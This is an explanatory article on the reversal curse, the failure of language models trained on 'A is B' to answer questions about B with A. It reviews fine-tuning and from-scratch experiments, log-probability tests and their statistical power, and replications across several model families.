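# Experimental evidence for the reversal curse in fine-tuned and pretrained language models

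## What the reversal curse is and how it is tested

The reversal curse is a failure of generalisation in large language models. A model that has learned a fact from sentences in one order ("A is B") often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. In one of their examples, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" could often say who Daphne Barrington was, but did no better than chance at naming the director of "A Journey Through Time".

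The finding concerns autoregressive language models, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama, which predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Pretraining, their first and largest stage of training, uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A forward question gives the entity that came first in the training text and asks for the second ("Who is Daphne Barrington?"). A reverse question gives the second and asks for the first ("Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"). The labels depend only on the order of the training text, so the question about the film would be the forward one if the training sentence had begun with the film.

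Some sentences should not be reversed. A model should not learn "tall is John" from "John is tall" (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*), and "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024, *The Factorization Curse*). The tests therefore use descriptions that fit exactly one person, or relations with a definite inverse, such as parent and child. A few relations, such as "is a sibling of", are symmetric, meaning that they read the same in both directions.

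### Origin of the finding

Two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, came across the effect while working on *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models can use facts from training that are not in the prompt, or "in context". The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then checked whether a model prompted as Pangolin would answer in German with no further hint. The paper notes among its limitations that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict the name when the prompt was "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The researchers called this the "Curse of Reversal" and published a separate paper on it the same month, September 2023.

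Other groups observed the reversal curse at about the same time. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, August 2023) estimated how much single training sequences affect a model's output, and found that this influence falls to nearly zero when the key phrases come in the opposite order. For *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies and found that they could not identify a person from their attributes. That paper circulated inside Meta on 18 September and became public a week later. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), a related project on how models absorb definitions, also found that word order within the definitions mattered. Because these groups used quite different methods, the effect is unlikely to be specific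 to one dataset or one fine-tuning service.

### What next-token training does and does not train

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens to its left:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Next-token training raises the factors on the right-hand side for each text in the training set. In practice it minimises the sum of their negative logarithms. Treating each word as one token, the sentence about Daphne Barrington trains predictions such as these:

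| Text to the left | Token whose probability rises |
|---|---|
| (start of the document) | Daphne |
| Daphne | Barrington |
| Daphne Barrington is the director of | A |
| Daphne Barrington is the director of A | Journey |
| Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through | Time |

To answer the reverse question, the model must assign a high probability to "Daphne" after text containing "the director of A Journey Through Time". The training sentence does not train this prediction, because the name comes before the film's title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on "A is B" reinforces the probability of B given A, while the reverse question depends on the probability of A given B.

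For any joint distribution over two items, P(B | A) × P(A) equals P(A | B) × P(B), so someone who knows P(A) and the forward probability P(B | A) for every A can work out the reverse probability P(A | B). Suppose thirty names are equally likely, and the description has a probability of 0.9 after the right name and probabilities that add up to 0.1 across the other twenty-nine. By Bayes' rule, the right name then has a probability of 0.9 given the description. A language model does not perform this calculation when it answers. Kitouni and colleagues show with a two-token example that a model can score well on the left-to-right product and badly on the right-to-left one, even though the two would be equal in a consistent distribution. The Bayes calculation gives the probability that a name came before the description in the original sentence, whereas in the reverse test the model must give the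 name after the description, in a different sentence.

Zhu and colleagues analysed the reversal curse in a simple model that takes one token as input and predicts one token. In the simplest version, the model stores all its knowledge in a square table of weights. The score for "y follows x" is in row x, column y, while the score for "x follows y" is in row y, column x. Training on the pair (x, y) can raise the first score but not the second. They then considered a training set with both orders of every pair except one, which gave the model many examples of reversal. They proved that, with large enough token vectors, the loss on the missing reversed pair stays high even as the training loss becomes arbitrarily low.

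That result is for a very small model and may not hold for deep networks. A deep network reuses its weights across many contexts, so an update that helps one prediction can change another. There is reason to expect the update to help the reverse order, because people vary the order in which they state a fact. A corpus that contains "A is B" is therefore more likely to contain "B is A" than one that doesn't. Berglund and colleagues argue that a model that had learned this regularity in pretraining would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after training on the forward one. Next-token training on a single sentence allows this effect but doesn't guarantee it, so it has to be tested experimentally.

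In these experiments, a training text presents "A is B" in only one order if A does not appear again after B. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested giving the model more context by adding sentences about Daphne Barrington after the one that names her film. Owain Evans, who managed the project, replied that a text of the form "A is B. A is also C" already contains both orders, since the second A follows B. The team's own training documents are single short sentences, which avoids this problem, possibly by design.

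### Two claims under one name

People use "reversal curse" for two different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

The strong claim is that training a model on one order of a fact teaches it nothing about the other order. Under this claim, after a model has trained on "name is description" and never on the reverse, P(name | description) is no higher than P(random name | description). This is close to the formal definition that Berglund and colleagues give in a footnote.

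The weak claim is that models answer reverse questions correctly less often than forward ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) says the concept has been "somewhat ambiguously defined" and uses a weak definition itself. That definition requires only that a model handle a relation well in one direction and have difficulties or make mistakes with the inverse.

A small but repeatable advantage for the correct name over random names would refute the strong claim, even if the model never produced the name, provided that the reverse order was absent from training. A success that depends on extra training data is harder to classify. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report 50% success on reversal tasks with a changed data recipe, against nearly zero with forward facts alone. This counts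 against the idea that autoregressive models *cannot* learn to reverse, but it does not affect the strong claim, which is about plain forward training.

Refuting the weak claim would require equal accuracy in both directions over a fair sample of facts, with answers of comparable difficulty, not just a single famous fact that a model can reverse.

Neither claim implies the other. If a model's training text stated every fact in both orders, the model might answer both kinds of question equally well even if the strong claim were true of it. Conversely, a model might learn a good deal about the reverse order from forward sentences and still do worse on reverse questions, because it learned the forward order better or because the reverse answers are more obscure.

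### Accuracy and log-probability

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated answer is the expected string. Berglund and colleagues generate answers at temperature zero, which picks the most probable token at every step, and phrase the questions in ways that did not occur in training. A model that has learned a list of thirty names and answers with one of them at random will be right 3.3% of the time, so a reverse accuracy of 3% is not evidence of knowledge. Exact match is also stricter on descriptions than on names, because longer answers have more ways to deviate from the expected wording.

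Exact match records only the model's top answer, so a name could become a hundred times more probable after training and still leave accuracy at zero if another continuation remained more probable. To detect such partial learning, experimenters look at the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a string. A log-probability of −10 (in natural logarithms) is a chance of about 1 in 22,000. A rise from −10 to −8 makes the name about seven times more likely. Such a rise would almost certainly not change accuracy, but it would refute the strong claim if it occurred only for correct names.

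The comparison needs a random name because of the last condition. The first two rows of the table above show that training also raises the probability of the name in general, even without a description, so a name from the training set may become more likely after any prompt. In the LessWrong discussion, someone reported an apparent success at reversal after fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise. A member of Berglund and colleagues' team replied that, with only one name in the training data, the model might just be producing "Tom Cruise" more often whatever the prompt. Comparing the correct name with another name from the same fine-tuning set removes this effect, because training has raised the general probability of both.

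In the original test, Berglund and colleagues averaged the log-probability of the correct name over ten reverse prompts for each of thirty invented people, and did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. They then tested whether the two sets of thirty averages differed. A test of this size can miss a small difference, and they concede that a negative result is hard to establish rigorously. Log-probability alone would not be enough either, because a statistically significant advantage for the correct name could be far too small to produce a correct answer, and people who use a model mostly care about the answer.

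In a control test, GPT-3 models of every size reversed a fact almost perfectly when the prompt stated it in one order and included three worked examples. This rules out the explanation that the models don't understand the question. The failure is therefore in recall, which means producing an answer without being shown it. Recognition, which means picking out or confirming the right answer when it is shown, is a separate ability and needs its own tests.

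### What each kind of test can establish

Fine-tuning on invented facts lets the experimenter control what the model learns about them. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that randomly pairing names with descriptions keeps the facts from conflicting with the pretraining text or being contaminated by it. If a film were real, a web page might already have said who directed it, in either order. This control makes fine-tuning a direct test of the strong claim, and the first such test found reverse accuracy close to zero.

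The test's weakness is that fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences doesn't much resemble pretraining, where facts appear in long and varied documents. Berglund and colleagues chose fine-tuning because of cost. One critic on LessWrong argued that a pretrained model has already learned to treat an unfamiliar name as belonging to someone unimportant, so fine-tuning has to overcome this tendency as well as supply the fact. The critic predicted that order would matter less if the same facts appeared in the pretraining data of strong models. Evans expected pretraining to give the same result as fine-tuning. He cited work by Grosse's group and GPT-4's errors about real people, but neither is a controlled pretraining experiment.

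Training from scratch on synthetic text comes closer to settling this, because the experimenter writes the whole corpus and knows every order in which each fact occurs. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this method because nobody can tell whether internet training data already contained an equivalent of the test question. However, their main experiments are limited to a small model, a 12-layer version of GPT-2, and to biographies built from sentence templates. A model may need far richer text before it learns that facts can be stated in either order.

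Questioning deployed models, by contrast, tests large models on real facts, with questions that resemble ones people actually ask. In the best-known version, a parent question asks for a celebrity's mother or father, and a child question gives the parent's name and asks for a child. A gap in accuracy between the two directly supports the weak claim. The cause of the gap is harder to determine because the training text is unknown. That text may contain hundreds of sentences that state a fact in one order and none in the other, and developers may also have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues say that their celebrity experiment is not a direct test of the reversal curse. Such results are evidence about the strong claim only if someone can find out which orders the training text contained.

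## Fine-tuning on invented celebrities

The original fine-tuning test is Experiment 1 in the paper by Berglund and colleagues. It uses ninety invented celebrities.

### The training documents

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions. Berglund and colleagues write that GPT-4 generated them as pairs, but according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, the team matched them at random afterwards. If GPT-4 chose the pairs, a name might suit its description slightly and give a model a clue. The reverse scores were so low that such a clue can hardly have mattered.

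The team randomly assigned the people to three subsets of thirty. In the name-first subset, which includes Daphne Barrington, every sentence gives the name before the description. In the description-first subset, every sentence gives the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". For the last thirty people, the training set contains both orders, in separate documents.

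GPT-4 also produced thirty paraphrases of each fact by filling in templates. In one, Daphne Barrington is "the acclaimed director of the virtual reality masterpiece, 'A Journey Through Time'". Every paraphrase keeps the original order of name and description. That gives 30 × 30 = 900 documents for the name-first subset, another 900 for the description-first subset and 1,800 for the people with both orders, 3,600 in all. The team included paraphrases because it had found in earlier work on fictitious chatbots that models generalise better from a fact stated in several ways.

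The people described in both orders give the model examples of facts that occur both ways round, and they don't appear in the test. Pretraining has probably taught the model this pattern already, but Berglund and colleagues thought that a model might treat invented facts differently from real ones. Half of the training documents are therefore about these people, which makes a failure to reverse the other facts stronger evidence of the reversal curse than it would be after training on name-first sentences alone. Thirty people is still a small number of examples from which to learn a general rule.

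### Training the models

The researchers used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune base versions of GPT-3 in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To choose the settings, they tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest model. Each of these runs passed over the data ten times, so each model was trained about 300 times on sentences linking Daphne Barrington to her film. The researchers then used the best combination for all four sizes and trained each size three times with different random seeds.

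A fine-tuning document can consist of a prompt, such as "Daphne Barrington was", and a completion that supplies the description. Some fine-tuning set-ups train a model to predict only the completion. If the name always came first, such a model would never be trained to produce it, and its failure to name Daphne Barrington would be weak evidence for the reversal curse. The team avoided this problem by training on the prompt as well as the completion. The model was therefore trained to produce "Daphne Barrington", but only near the start of a document and never after a description of her.

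### Two questions about Daphne Barrington

After training, the team tested the model with ten forward prompts and ten reverse prompts for each fact. This is one of the forward prompts for Daphne Barrington:

> Ever heard of Daphne Barrington? They're the person who

And this is one of the reverse prompts:

> Q: Who is the director of "A Journey Through Time"? A:

Other reverse prompts are unfinished statements, such as one that begins "Known for being" and goes on to the description. With thirty people and ten prompts, each percentage below covers 300 answers from each trained model. These are the exact-match results for the largest model, GPT-3-175B, with the standard deviation after each figure:

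| Order in training | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first (Daphne Barrington) | 50.0% ± 2.1 (answer is a description) | 0.0% ± 0.0 (answer is a name) |
| Description first (Uriah Hawthorne) | 96.7% ± 1.2 (answer is a name) | 0.1% ± 0.1 (answer is a description) |

When prompted with the name of one of the thirty invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the model gave the right description about half the time. It essentially never gave the right name when asked the reverse question, such as who had directed Barrington's film.

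The test prompts are supposed to use wordings that did not occur in training, but at least one may have. The paper gives the phrase "known far and wide for being" both as an example of a training paraphrase and in its list of held-out prompts. If the wordings did overlap, the forward score for name-first facts would be a little too high, but this could not explain the score of zero in the reverse direction.

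### Why the two forward scores differ

Exact match is stricter when the answer is a description than when it is a name, so the model need not have learned description-first facts twice as well as name-first facts to score twice as high on them in the forward direction. Daphne Barrington's description, for example, appeared in training both with and without words such as "acclaimed" and "virtual reality masterpiece", so a model could have learned the fact and still be marked wrong for producing another version. Berglund and colleagues give this as part of the reason for the lower score on name-first facts. The gap widened when they trained the smallest model on a larger dataset with more paraphrases per fact.

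For the same reason, the effect of order is better measured by comparing questions that ask for the same kind of answer than by reading across a row of the table, which compares a name with a description. When the answer is a name, the model scores 96.7% if training put the description first and 0.0% if training put the name first. Both cases use the same ten prompt templates, and people were assigned to the subsets at random, so the order of the training sentences is the main thing that differs. When the answer is a description, the model scores 50.0% if training put the name first and 0.1% if training put the description first. Both differences are very large, and the strictness of exact match can't account for them.

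### What a guessing model would score

A model that guessed uniformly among the thirty names in the right subset would answer about ten of the 300 reverse questions correctly, or 3.3%. GPT-3-175B did worse, which suggests that it was not guessing this way.

A score below chance has a simple explanation. In the training data, sixty names appear after a description, thirty from the description-first subset and thirty from people with both orders. Names from the name-first subset, such as Daphne Barrington, never do. A model may learn from this that a description is followed by one of those sixty names, which are all wrong answers for the name-first subset. Its expected score would then be 0% rather than 3.3%.

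Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* and found a very similar result. They fine-tuned the model on 3,600 of these sentences, some with the name first and others about people described in both orders. For each reverse question, they compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probabilities it gave three wrong names from the dataset, so random choice would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always gave higher probabilities to names that had been targets in training, regardless of the description.

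This makes the zero in the accuracy table harder to interpret. The model may have learned nothing about the link from the film to Daphne Barrington, or it may have learned a little but still give far more probability to names that have followed other descriptions. The documents meant to help the model generalise may even have lowered reverse accuracy by training it to put sixty other names in the same position in the sentence. Exact match can't distinguish a weakly learned link from one that wasn't learned at all, so the strong claim depends heavily on the log-probabilities.

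### The log-probability test

Berglund and colleagues ran the log-probability test only on the name-first subset. For each trained model, they computed thirty average log-probabilities for correct names and thirty for random wrong names, each over ten reverse prompts.

They compared the two sets with a paired t-test, which checks whether the means differ, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which checks whether the values have the same distribution. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The table shows all twelve runs. The gap is the mean for correct names minus the mean for random names, so a positive gap would be a sign of reversal.

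| Model size | Correct name | Random name | Gap | p, t-test | p, KS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69 | −10.54 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 350M | −10.71 | −10.28 | −0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 350M | −11.12 | −10.15 | −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1.3B | −10.31 | −9.32 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 1.3B | −9.93 | −9.65 | −0.28 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1.3B | −11.43 | −10.98 | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 6.7B | −10.41 | −9.61 | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
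| 6.7B | −10.56 | −10.00 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 6.7B | −10.20 | −9.26 | −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 175B | −10.47 | −10.28 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 175B | −19.49 | −18.79 | −0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 175B | −10.87 | −11.15 | +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

No p-value is below 0.05. The lowest, 0.07, comes from a run in which the correct name was *less* probable than the random one. Larger models show no sign of doing better, although the largest has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

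A typical log-probability in the table is −10.5, which is a probability of about 1 in 36,000 if the logarithms are natural. That probability would have to rise by a factor of thousands for the model to produce the name regularly, as it does for Uriah Hawthorne's group. A rise that large would certainly have shown up in the test, and none did, so the model learned nothing in the reverse direction comparable to what it learned in the forward direction.

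### What thirty pairs can detect

The test is less able to rule out small effects. The size of each gap and its t-test p-value imply a standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. The standard error is between 0.5 and 0.7 in ten of the twelve runs. The other two runs, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 1.6, are both of the 175B model, so the test is least precise for the most important model.

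With a standard error of 0.6, the gap in log-probability must reach about 1.2 to be significant on the t-test, which would make the correct name more than three times as probable as the random one. The true gap would need to be about 1.7, or nearly sixfold, for a run to have a four-in-five chance of reaching significance. If training on the forward sentence doubled the probability of the correct name in reverse, a single run would miss the effect about four times in five. The KS test also has little power with only thirty values in each set. Its p-value falls below 0.05 only if, at some log-probability, the number of values below that point differs between the two sets by at least eleven.

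The observed gaps average about −0.5 across the twelve runs. A run with that gap and a standard error of 0.6 is consistent with a true advantage of up to about 0.7, which would make the correct name about twice as probable as a random one. Any reverse learning in a typical run therefore probably had no larger effect than this, though the bound depends on how well the random names were chosen.

Most of the noise comes from differences between names. A standard error of 0.6 over thirty pairs implies that the gap has a standard deviation of about 3.3 across pairs, a factor of more than 25 in probability. Longer or rarer names have a low log-probability after any prompt. Testing more people would reduce this noise much more than training more seeds on the same people.

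### The choice of random names

In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name had a lower average than the random name. If the runs were independent and both results were equally likely, at least eleven of the twelve would have the same result only about 0.6% of the time. Taken at face value, this would mean training on a fact made its reversal less likely.

The twelve runs aren't independent, though. They all use the same thirty people, descriptions and ten prompts, and the four models are from one family. A name with an unusual spelling will tend to have a low probability in every run. If the team also drew the random names once and used them throughout, an unlucky draw would tilt all twelve results in the same direction, and the table would be closer to one measurement than to twelve.

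A more troubling possibility is that the comparison was tilted from the start. The log-probability of a name after a description has two parts:

log P(name | description) = general level of that name after descriptions + effect of this particular description

Under the strong claim, the second part is zero for facts the model has seen only with the name first. But the measured gap also includes the difference between the general levels of the correct and random names. That difference averages out if both names come from the name-first subset, but not if the random names come from the whole dataset, because the model has learned to produce many of those names after descriptions.

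Berglund and colleagues describe the comparison name both as "a random name from the finetuning set" and as "a randomly chosen incorrect name". Neither phrase identifies the subset. If the draw covered the whole fine-tuning set, then sixty of the eighty-nine wrong names available for any question had appeared after descriptions in training. About two-thirds of the random names would have had an unfair advantage, which could hide a small amount of reverse learning and would also explain the repeated negative gaps. The gaps look rather small for this, given Gemini's strong bias toward such names, so perhaps the team did draw from the name-first subset, though that is only a guess from the numbers.

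In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) reduced this imbalance. They used a version of the dataset with 120 names and added 120 training examples in which the model had to output a random name without any description, so every name was sometimes a target. After plain fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed on the reverse questions, and allowing it sixteen attempts per question brought no improvement. If it had been choosing evenly among the 120 names, it would have produced the right one within sixteen attempts about 12% of the time. It evidently still favoured certain names, which is not surprising, since half of the names had also followed descriptions in training. The study measured only whether the generated name was correct, so it can't rule out a small change in the correct name's probability.

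Keeping the name fixed and changing the description controls for the name's baseline probability and length. For example, one can test whether "Daphne Barrington" is more probable after a description of her own film than after a description of somebody else. Berglund and colleagues made this comparison in a smaller experiment, which used another model, Llama-7b, and only one fact in the training data, and found no difference.

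### The same facts in the prompt

The last part of Experiment 1 is a control that includes the fact in the prompt. For Daphne Barrington, the prompt contains a statement that she is the director of "A Journey Through Time", the question of who the director is, and the start of the answer, "The person you are asking for is". The team also ran the control in the other direction, putting the description first in the statement and the name in the question.

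| Model size | Statement has name first | Statement has description first |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 100% | 96.67% |
| 1.3B | 100% | 100% |
| 6.7B | 100% | 100% |
| 175B | 100% | 100% |

The only figure below 100% corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 30. So even the smallest GPT-3 model could understand the question, write out the invented names, and reproduce whole descriptions accurately enough to count as exact matches. A lack of these abilities can't explain the failure after fine-tuning.

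The control is easy in one respect. With one statement and three worked examples, the prompt contains only a handful of names, so a model can succeed by copying the name from the last statement. After fine-tuning, the model has to find the person who fits the description among many others.

Lampinen and colleagues closed most of this gap by putting the entire training dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model now had to match each description to the right person among everyone in the dataset, and it scored close to 100%. When it was instead fine-tuned on the same sentences, it gave almost no correct answers. With neither fine-tuning nor the dataset in its prompt, Gemini scored near chance, so it had not learned the answers in pretraining.

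Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington may change how the model represents her name, so that the representation carries information about the film. The same update may not add information about her to the representation of the film, even though that would make sense, because the update depends only on how well the model predicts the words of that sentence in order.

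## Repeating the fine-tuning test with other data, models and sizes

A badly chosen learning rate, too few training sentences or a quirk of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could each have produced the score of zero in Experiment 1. Berglund and colleagues checked several of these explanations, and other groups have since run similar tests on about ten more models.

### Settings and dataset size

The learning rate controls how far each update moves a model's weights, and the batch size is the number of documents that contribute to one update. With poor values, a model may memorise its training text without generalising from it. The team tried twenty combinations on GPT-3-350M, with learning rates spanning an eightfold range and batch sizes from 1 to 16. Reverse accuracy was near zero with all of them.

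Users of OpenAI's service can't see the whole training procedure, so the researchers also fine-tuned Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. They updated all of its weights and tried twelve combinations of learning rate and batch size. Reverse accuracy was again near zero for every combination.

They then enlarged the dataset to 100 people in each subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact, up from thirty of each. That made 40,000 documents, half of them about people described in both orders. A single run of GPT-3-350M gave these exact-match scores:

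| Order in training | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

When the answer is a name, accuracy is therefore 99.9% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the reverse direction, while guessing among the 100 names in a subset would give 1%. The scores for descriptions are less informative because exact match is even stricter when each description has 100 wordings, so a zero in the reverse direction is not far below the score in the trained direction.

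### Prompt tuning

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and learns a short series of vectors. These go before the word vectors of every input and need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts them until the model gives the desired continuation.

Berglund and colleagues used prompt tuning to teach Llama-7b a single fact about Daphne Barrington, in thirty wordings that put her name before her description. After training, the loss (the negative log-probability of the expected text) was low for new wordings in the same order. The loss on her name was about the same after her own description as after someone else's. These results are averages over ten random seeds.

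The prompt-tuning test is the weakest of the researchers' checks. It used only one fact, and they initialised the learned vectors with wordings of the training sentence itself. At the start of training, the model had something close to the fact in its prompt and could have copied the name after any description, right or wrong. It isn't clear how much of this survived the training. Prompt tuning also stores nothing in the weights, so it is a poor stand-in for how a model learns facts in pretraining.

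### Instructions in reverse

Balesni and Stickland, who had first noticed the reversal curse, designed the initial version of another test, Experiment 3 in the paper. It replaces facts about people with instructions about how to answer questions. There are two training sets with the same questions and answers, which differ only in the order within each instruction:

| Training set | Example of an instruction |
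|---|---|
| Question first | Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web" |
| Answer first | Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?" |

Each set has 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training text includes both the instruction and a worked example, which is the question followed by its answer. For the other 100, which are used for testing, it includes only the instruction. The researchers give the model one of these 100 questions, followed by "A:", and check whether it produces the answer from the instruction. The question comes first in the test, so only the answer-first set requires reversal.

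The experiment used three Llama-1 models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Each size was first trained for five passes through the data with each of twelve combinations of learning rate and batch size, and then for twenty passes with the best combination, using five random seeds. All three sizes scored above 80% after training on question-first instructions and below 7% after training on answer-first ones.

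This comparison is cleaner than the celebrity test in one respect, because models trained on either set are tested on the same questions with the same expected answers, so the answers are no easier in one direction than in the other. The 1,000 worked examples also demonstrate the required step, since each one restates an answer-first instruction with the question first.

The experiment extends the evidence about how word order affects recall from descriptions of people to another kind of content. The high score doesn't show that the models had learned to follow instructions. In a question-first instruction, the answer comes almost directly after the question, much as it does in the test, so a model could score well just by continuing familiar text.

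### Why 7% is probably chance

If the 1,100 answers are all different, a model that picked one at random would be right about 0.1% of the time, so a score of up to 7% looks like a sign of learning.

Berglund and colleagues think this result is due to chance, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions. A model that has learned nothing from the instruction about *Charlotte's Web* can still answer a question about a favourite childhood book with a book title. If the training set contained fifteen plausible titles, picking one at random would succeed 6.7% of the time. The model might also name *Charlotte's Web* without any fine-tuning, since it is a popular children's book.

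The course of training supports this explanation. Reverse accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7% throughout the twenty passes, whereas a model slowly learning the links should have improved. With 100 test questions, that range is a difference of seven correct answers.

A direct check would be to shuffle the answers in the 100 held-out instructions among questions of the same type and train again. If the model still matched about 7% of the original answers, the instructions would have contributed nothing to its accuracy. The researchers report only exact-match accuracy for this experiment, which could miss a small rise in the probability of the right answer.

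### Training on more facts in both orders

Including descriptions of 30 or 100 people in both orders in the fine-tuning data did not help GPT-3 reverse the other facts. Llama did no better with 1,000 worked examples. Later experiments used many more examples.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, grouped 20,000 made-up code names into 10,000 pairs and described every pair in sentences such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". For half of the pairs, they also included the reverse, such as "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". They trained a small transformer from scratch on these sentences for 500 passes. It scored 0.0% on reversing the other 5,000 pairs.

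Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used a still more favourable dataset of 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 symbols and twenty relations that each have an inverse. The training set contains 19,800 of these facts in both orders and the other 200 in only one. A model trained from scratch on next-token prediction had near-zero reverse accuracy on those 200.

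The second dataset, which uses symbols, also avoids the celebrity data's bias against names that never follow a description. Each symbol comes first in twenty facts, and nearly all of these also appear in reverse, with the symbol at the end. The model therefore had plenty of practice at producing each symbol at the end of a fact, but it still didn't produce the symbol when prompted with the one fact that never appeared in reverse.

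Both models were small and began with no knowledge of language. A large pretrained model might need fewer examples or make better use of them. Coda-Forno and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters, on comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They included the reverse of 40% of the sentences. The model's reverse accuracy on the remaining comparisons was also near zero.

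### The same test on other models

Several groups have fine-tuned other models on one-way facts, mostly as a baseline for testing a change to training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, from Renmin University of China, reports fine-tuning two Llama models and two GLM models on the original 3,600 sentences. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Golovneva and colleagues, who also used invented celebrities, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and two 1.4-billion-parameter models that they had pretrained themselves, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

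Ma and colleagues instead paired everyday first names at random, as husbands and wives or as parents and children, with 100 pairs for each relation. Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on passages from Wikipedia. The table covers only ordinary next-token fine-tuning. In cells with two figures, the first is for facts trained with the name first and the second is for facts trained with the description first.

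| Model | Size | Training facts | Forward (%) | Reverse (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 2B | Invented celebrities | 69.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* |
| GLM | 10B | Invented celebrities | 72.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* |
| Llama | 7B | Invented celebrities | 67.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* |
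| Llama | 13B | Invented celebrities | 58.7 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* |
| Llama-2 design, 1 trillion tokens | 1.4B | Invented celebrities | 75.0 / 99.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Llama-2 design, 2 trillion tokens | 1.4B | Invented celebrities | 77.3 / 98.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Llama-2 | 7B | Invented celebrities | 80.3 / 96.0 | 0.0 / 4.0 | Golovneva and colleagues |
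| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Not public | Invented celebrities | – | Close to 0 | Lampinen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | Invented celebrities; nonsense words | – | Near 0 | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-Instruct | 1B | Spouses; parents and children | – | Around 0 | Ma and colleagues |
| Mistral | 7B | Wikipedia passages | 21 | 5.2 | Kitouni and colleagues |

A dash marks a test without a comparable forward accuracy. Ma and colleagues, for instance, report that the loss on the forward training sentences fell to zero, which shows that the model had memorised them but not that it could answer a reworded forward question.

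### Model family and scale

Including GPT-3, these tests cover six model families, and none of the models recalled invented facts in reverse more often than chance. The failure therefore doesn't depend on one company's pretraining data or one fine-tuning service, and it occurs both with LoRA and when all the weights are updated. The models are all transformers, though, so the table doesn't show whether other kinds of network fail in the same way.

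GLM's pretraining includes filling gaps in a text using the words on both sides, which trains it to predict earlier words from later ones. It still showed the reversal curse when it learned new facts through next-token training. Golovneva and colleagues found a similar result with a 1.4B model that had seen reversed text in pretraining. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 0.0% on reverse questions about name-first facts and 0.3% on those about description-first facts. In these tests, reverse recall seems to depend much more on how the model learns the particular fact than on how it was pretrained.

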